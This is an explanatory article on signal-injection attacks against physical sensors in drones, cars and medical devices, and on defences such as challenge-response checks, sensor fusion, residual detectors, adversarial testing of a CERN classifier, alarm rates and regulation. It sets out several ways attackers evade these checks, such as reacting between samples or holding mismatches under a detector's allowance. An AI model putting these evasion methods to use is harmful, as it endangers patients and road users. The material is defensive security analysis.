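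A second converter with a different sampling rate can reveal aliasing. Xiao and colleagues recommend this kind of redundancy inside a single sensor as a simpler alternative to adding whole sensors, since a second motion sensor on a drone would require changes to the circuit board and the flight software. For example, the fictitious fall detector, which samples 100 times a second, could add a converter that samples 110 times a second.

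| Vibration | First converter records | Second converter records |
|---|---|---|
| Real movement at 3 Hz | 3 Hz | 3 Hz |
| False vibration at 1,003 Hz | 3 Hz | 13 Hz |
| False vibration at 1,103 Hz | 3 Hz | 3 Hz |

The two converters' readings match for the real movement and differ for the first false one, although both recorded waves lie in the signal band. The last row shows how an adaptive attacker could evade this comparison. Because 1,100 Hz is a multiple of both sampling rates, 100 and 110 Hz, both converters record the same wave for a vibration just above 1,100 Hz. The designer should therefore choose sampling rates whose common multiples lie far from the sensor's resonance. The comparison cannot detect a constant offset from a clipped amplifier, because both converters would record it equally.

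### Going quiet at random moments

Sensors that emit their own signal, such as lidar and radar, give defenders another way to check for an attacker. In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, and they extended it a year later in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*.

1. The sensor stops emitting at a random moment.
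2. The receiver keeps measuring and should detect only background noise.
3. If it detects a stronger signal, that signal must come from another transmitter, and the device stops trusting the reading.

This works even if the attacker copies the sensor's signal perfectly, because the copy arrives when there should be no signal. It relies on the attacker taking some time to notice the silence and stop transmitting.

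Shin and colleagues showed in 2016 that this reliance was a mistake. In *Sampling Race*, they pointed out that a digital device measures only at intervals, so an attacker who reacts between two samples leaves no trace. Suppose the attacker takes a time $\tau$ to stop transmitting and the device takes a sample every $T$ seconds. If the silences begin at random moments between samples, the chance that one silence exposes the attack is

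$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{T}\right).$$

For example, if the device samples every 100 microseconds and the attacker reacts in 5 microseconds, each silence has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attack. Over twenty silences, the chance rises to about 64 percent. But if the same clock controls the silences and the samples, the first sample might always come 100 microseconds after the silence begins, and the silences would never expose the attack.

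Sampling faster helps, but the sensor's own delays limit how much. If the sensor's signal takes 10 microseconds to fade from the receiver, the device has to ignore those 10 microseconds, and an attacker who reacts in 5 can stop transmitting in time to avoid detection. Barua and Al Faruque report that Shin and colleagues got past PyCRA with a low-cost circuit. They concluded in 2022 that active sensors had no effective general defence. Lidar makers have since introduced pulse fingerprints, but a concentrated flood of pulses defeated two fingerprinted lidars in 2025.

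The check that Zhang and Rasmussen proposed in 2020 for thermometers and similar sensors is less exposed to this race. It also looks for a signal when there should be none, but the sensor that the device switches off is not designed to emit anything, so the attacker has no strong signal to follow. The attacker would have to pick up faint radio leakage from the circuit, which Jiang and colleagues say often requires being close to the target. A shield would weaken both this leakage and the attack.

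Neither check authenticates the measured quantity, so a thermometer would also pass while someone warmed it with a hair dryer.

### When several sensors help

Combining several sensors, called sensor fusion, helps if an attacker can falsify only some of them. The software usually favours the most accurate ones. For two independent position estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best weighted average is

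$$\hat x = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

In an invented example, a car combines lidar with satellite positioning, which has a typical error of one metre. An attacker shifts the satellite position by six metres. The software rejects a sensor if the two position estimates differ by more than three times their expected difference, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical errors of the two estimates.

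| Conditions | Lidar's typical error | Weight of the satellite position | Difference divided by expected difference | Error in the combined position if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.1 m | 1% | 6.0, rejected | 0.06 m |
| Fog | 3 m | 90% | 1.9, accepted | 5.4 m |

In clear weather the attack fails because the software would reject the false position, and would give it little weight even if it were accepted. In fog the same false position passes the test and moves the car's estimated position by more than the width of a lane. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this kind of takeover with forged satellite signals, and Xiao and colleagues describe a similar result for software that estimates a device's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. In both cases, the attacker only had to falsify the dominant sensor.

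An attacker can wait for natural fog. A car can reduce this risk by limiting how much weight any single sensor can gain, and by driving more slowly when only one accurate sensor is left.

The other way to defeat fusion is to exploit a weakness that the sensors share. Xiao and colleagues note that adding more sensors doesn't stop interference that arrives through the power supply, because it can reach them all. In Tu and colleagues' test chamber, one radio tone shifted the readings of two thermometers together. Sensors that work on different physical principles and have separate power supplies are much less likely to fail together. Xiao and colleagues also suggest building several masses with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one of them unaffected. An attacker could respond by playing several tones at once.

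Recent results on sensor fusion are mixed. In 2026, Nagata and colleagues used motion sensors to detect false shifts in a lidar's position estimate. But in Huang and colleagues' 2025 tests on a headset, the conflict between false motion readings and correct camera images made the software discard a good position estimate and reset. Fusion needs a rule for deciding which sensor to trust, and a rule that handles ordinary faults may not work against an attacker who can choose when the sensors disagree.

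### Rejecting readings that do not fit

A device that acts on its surroundings can partly predict its next sensor reading. If a drone speeds up the motors on its left side, its gyroscope should soon report a roll to the right. Xiao and colleagues describe two methods that use a model of the vehicle to predict such responses and treat a large mismatch with the actual reading as a possible attack. The older method uses a linear model, and the newer one allows for nonlinear behaviour.

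Small mismatches are harder to judge because no model is perfect. A standard solution is to add them up over time. If $r_n$ is the size of the mismatch at second $n$ and $b$ an allowance for normal errors, the device computes

$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1} + r_n - b)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a limit. Suppose $b$ is 0.3 and the limit is 4. A steady mismatch of 0.5 adds 0.2 each second and triggers the alarm after about 20 seconds, even though no single reading looks alarming. An adaptive attacker who keeps the mismatch at 0.3 never triggers it. The attacker can then cause only a small error at any moment, but in a gyroscope even a small error adds up to a large false turn.

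This check depends on knowing what the device has just done, so it suits drones and incubators better than a heart monitor, which only takes measurements. A monitor can reject readings that are physically impossible or unlike anything in its training data, but a copied heartbeat is designed to resemble that data.

### Testing through the deployed preprocessing

Software usually rescales a recording before it reaches a classifier, and a test that skips this step can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) measured this error for a network at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network uses recordings from two radiation sensors to help operators align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam.

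The software subtracts each recording's average, divides the result by its standard deviation, and fills any unused space with zeros. A test that alters the network's input after these steps can change the zeros or produce a recording whose average isn't zero, and no sensor signal could cause either. Fink and colleagues instead altered the raw signal and ran it through the same software as in real use. They allowed disturbances of up to 12 percent of the signal's standard deviation, with part of the disturbance shared by both sensors because the same beam affects both.

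The network was robust on only 9.5 percent of 296 recordings in the naive test, compared with 79.4 percent in the realistic one. When the researchers checked the naive test's attacks against the real software and the permitted noise, the naive figure rose to 76.7 percent, so most of those attacks could not have happened. Even the realistic figure is an upper bound, because the search may have missed some harmful disturbances. Training the network on such disturbances raised the realistic figure to 86.2 percent without lowering accuracy on clean recordings.

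Fink and colleagues modelled plausible noise rather than a deliberate attacker. For an attacker, the naive test, which adds the disturbance after the rescaling, could err in the opposite direction. If someone injects a signal with nine times the power of the real one, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so the rescaling shrinks the real signal to about a third of its normal size. The naive test would miss this shrinkage. A constant offset, however, would disappear when the software subtracts the average.

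For an adaptive attacker, the test also has to include the detector. If $c(s,a)$ is what the sensing chain records when the real signal is $s$ and the attacker transmits $a$, the tester looks for

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \Big[L\big(f(p(c(s,a))),\,y\big) - \lambda\, D(c(s,a))\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the preprocessing, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. $A$ contains every signal the attacker's equipment could send, so a realistic limit on power replaces the usual limit on the size of the disturbance.

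This search should start from copied signals, such as a recorded heartbeat, as well as random ones, because a search that starts from small disturbances might never find the copied signals. Testers should also vary the waveform, because a defence that passes a test with single tones might fail against a more complex wave. In the Virginia Tech dissertation, replacing the usual single tone with a more complex wave raised the success rate of attacks on digital wiring from below 50 percent to 75 percent.

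Software can search many signals quickly, but the results depend on how well $c$ describes the hardware, so the tester should repeat the best attacks on the real device. Jiang and colleagues also ask researchers to report the voltage that the attack induces at a fixed point in the circuit, so that they can compare attacks from laboratories that used different transmitters.

### The alarm burden

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent sounds precise. But if it checks one-second windows all day, it produces

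$$0.001 \times 86{,}400 = 86.4$$

false alarms a day. A ward with 20 such devices would have about 1,700, or more than one a minute.

Nearly every alarm would be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one window in a million contains an attack and the detector catches 99 percent of them. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.99\times 10^{-6}}{0.99\times 10^{-6} + 0.001} \approx 0.001,$$

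or about one in a thousand. Nurses would soon learn to ignore the alarm, including the one that mattered.

The device could raise an alarm only after three suspicious windows in a row. But false alarms are rarely independent. For example, a phone left beside a thermometer disturbs every window until someone moves it. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next window, the rule still produces about 22 false alarms a day, compared with about one every 32 years if they were independent.

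Waiting also gives the attacker time. Three seconds hardly matter for an incubator, but a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in that time. The rule also does not stop a sustained attack. Fink and colleagues built a single disturbance that kept their network's output wrong over a run of neighbouring windows.

Showing that a detector raises few false alarms takes far more data than most studies collect. If a test of $N$ independent windows produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. Zhang's 100 undisturbed measurements are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3 percent. To show that a device checking one window a second raises less than one false alarm a month, the manufacturer would need about 7.8 million clean windows without a false alarm, or 90 days of recording. The recordings should come from places where people will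 use the device, because a laboratory has fewer phones and motors nearby.

### Safe fallbacks

Stopping is often the obvious response when a device rejects a sensor reading, but it can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, a drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot lifting a patient can't let go. If a car brakes whenever its lidar detects interference, an attacker who cannot forge a convincing object can still stop it with crude noise.

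The choice depends on two harms. Let $C$ be the harm of acting on a false reading, $F$ the harm of falling back when the reading was in fact correct, and $p$ the chance that the reading is false. Ignoring any harm that the fallback does during a real attack, the device should fall back if

$$p > \frac{F}{F+C}.$$

After a single alarm from the detector above, $p$ is about one in a thousand, so falling back is worthwhile only if acting on a false reading would be about a thousand times as harmful as an unnecessary fallback. A fallback that asks a nurse to check an incubator easily meets that condition, but one that withholds a defibrillator's shock does not.

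A device can therefore respond in stages, starting with the least disruptive response. A car could first slow down slightly and rely more on its cameras, then pull over if the interference continues. It could also briefly estimate its position from its speed. If its speed measurement is off by 1 percent, the position error at 60 km/h is half a metre after three seconds but five metres after half a minute. The car could use this estimate long enough to leave the lane, but not in place of the lidar for a whole journey.

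The fallback must not depend on the sensor under attack or on another with the same weakness. An incubator that switches from skin temperature to air temperature gains little if the same tone shifts both readings. The system should also return to normal operation slowly, because an attacker who switches the interference on and off could otherwise make it change modes repeatedly.

### What tests and rules require

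Most electronic devices have to pass electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) tests, which show that they work amid ordinary interference and don't cause too much themselves. Jiang and colleagues describe EMC as a compromise between cost, size, performance and regulation, and argue that poor EMC isn't the only reason attacks succeed. A device can pass the tests and still be vulnerable, because they cover only some radio frequencies and don't include ultrasound or laser light.

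The international EMC standard for medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-2, bases its test levels on the interference that is reasonably foreseeable where the device will be used. It requires devices to withstand stronger radio fields in homes than in hospitals. An attacker has no reason to stay within those levels. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give reasonable assurance of the devices' cybersecurity. This requirement does not cover an incubator that cannot connect to the internet, although an attack with a radio tone needs no such connection.

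For cars, UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new models, comes closest to covering signal injection. It requires manufacturers to assess a list of threats and to test the protections they choose. The list includes falsifying a sensor's readings, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation lets manufacturers choose their test methods, so a carmaker could comply without testing its lidar against laser attacks.

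The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A forged heartbeat fits that wording poorly, because the model classifies it correctly, but the broader duty to resist outside manipulation seems to cover it. These requirements don't apply to cars, which have their own approval rules.

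None of these four texts describes a test in which the tester acts as an attacker and picks the signal most likely to cause a harmful reading. EMC laboratories already have the transmitters and shielded rooms for the radio part of such a test. For sensors too old to redesign, Xiao and colleagues ask manufacturers to at least describe the weakness in the data sheet, so that engineers know about it before building the sensor into a device.
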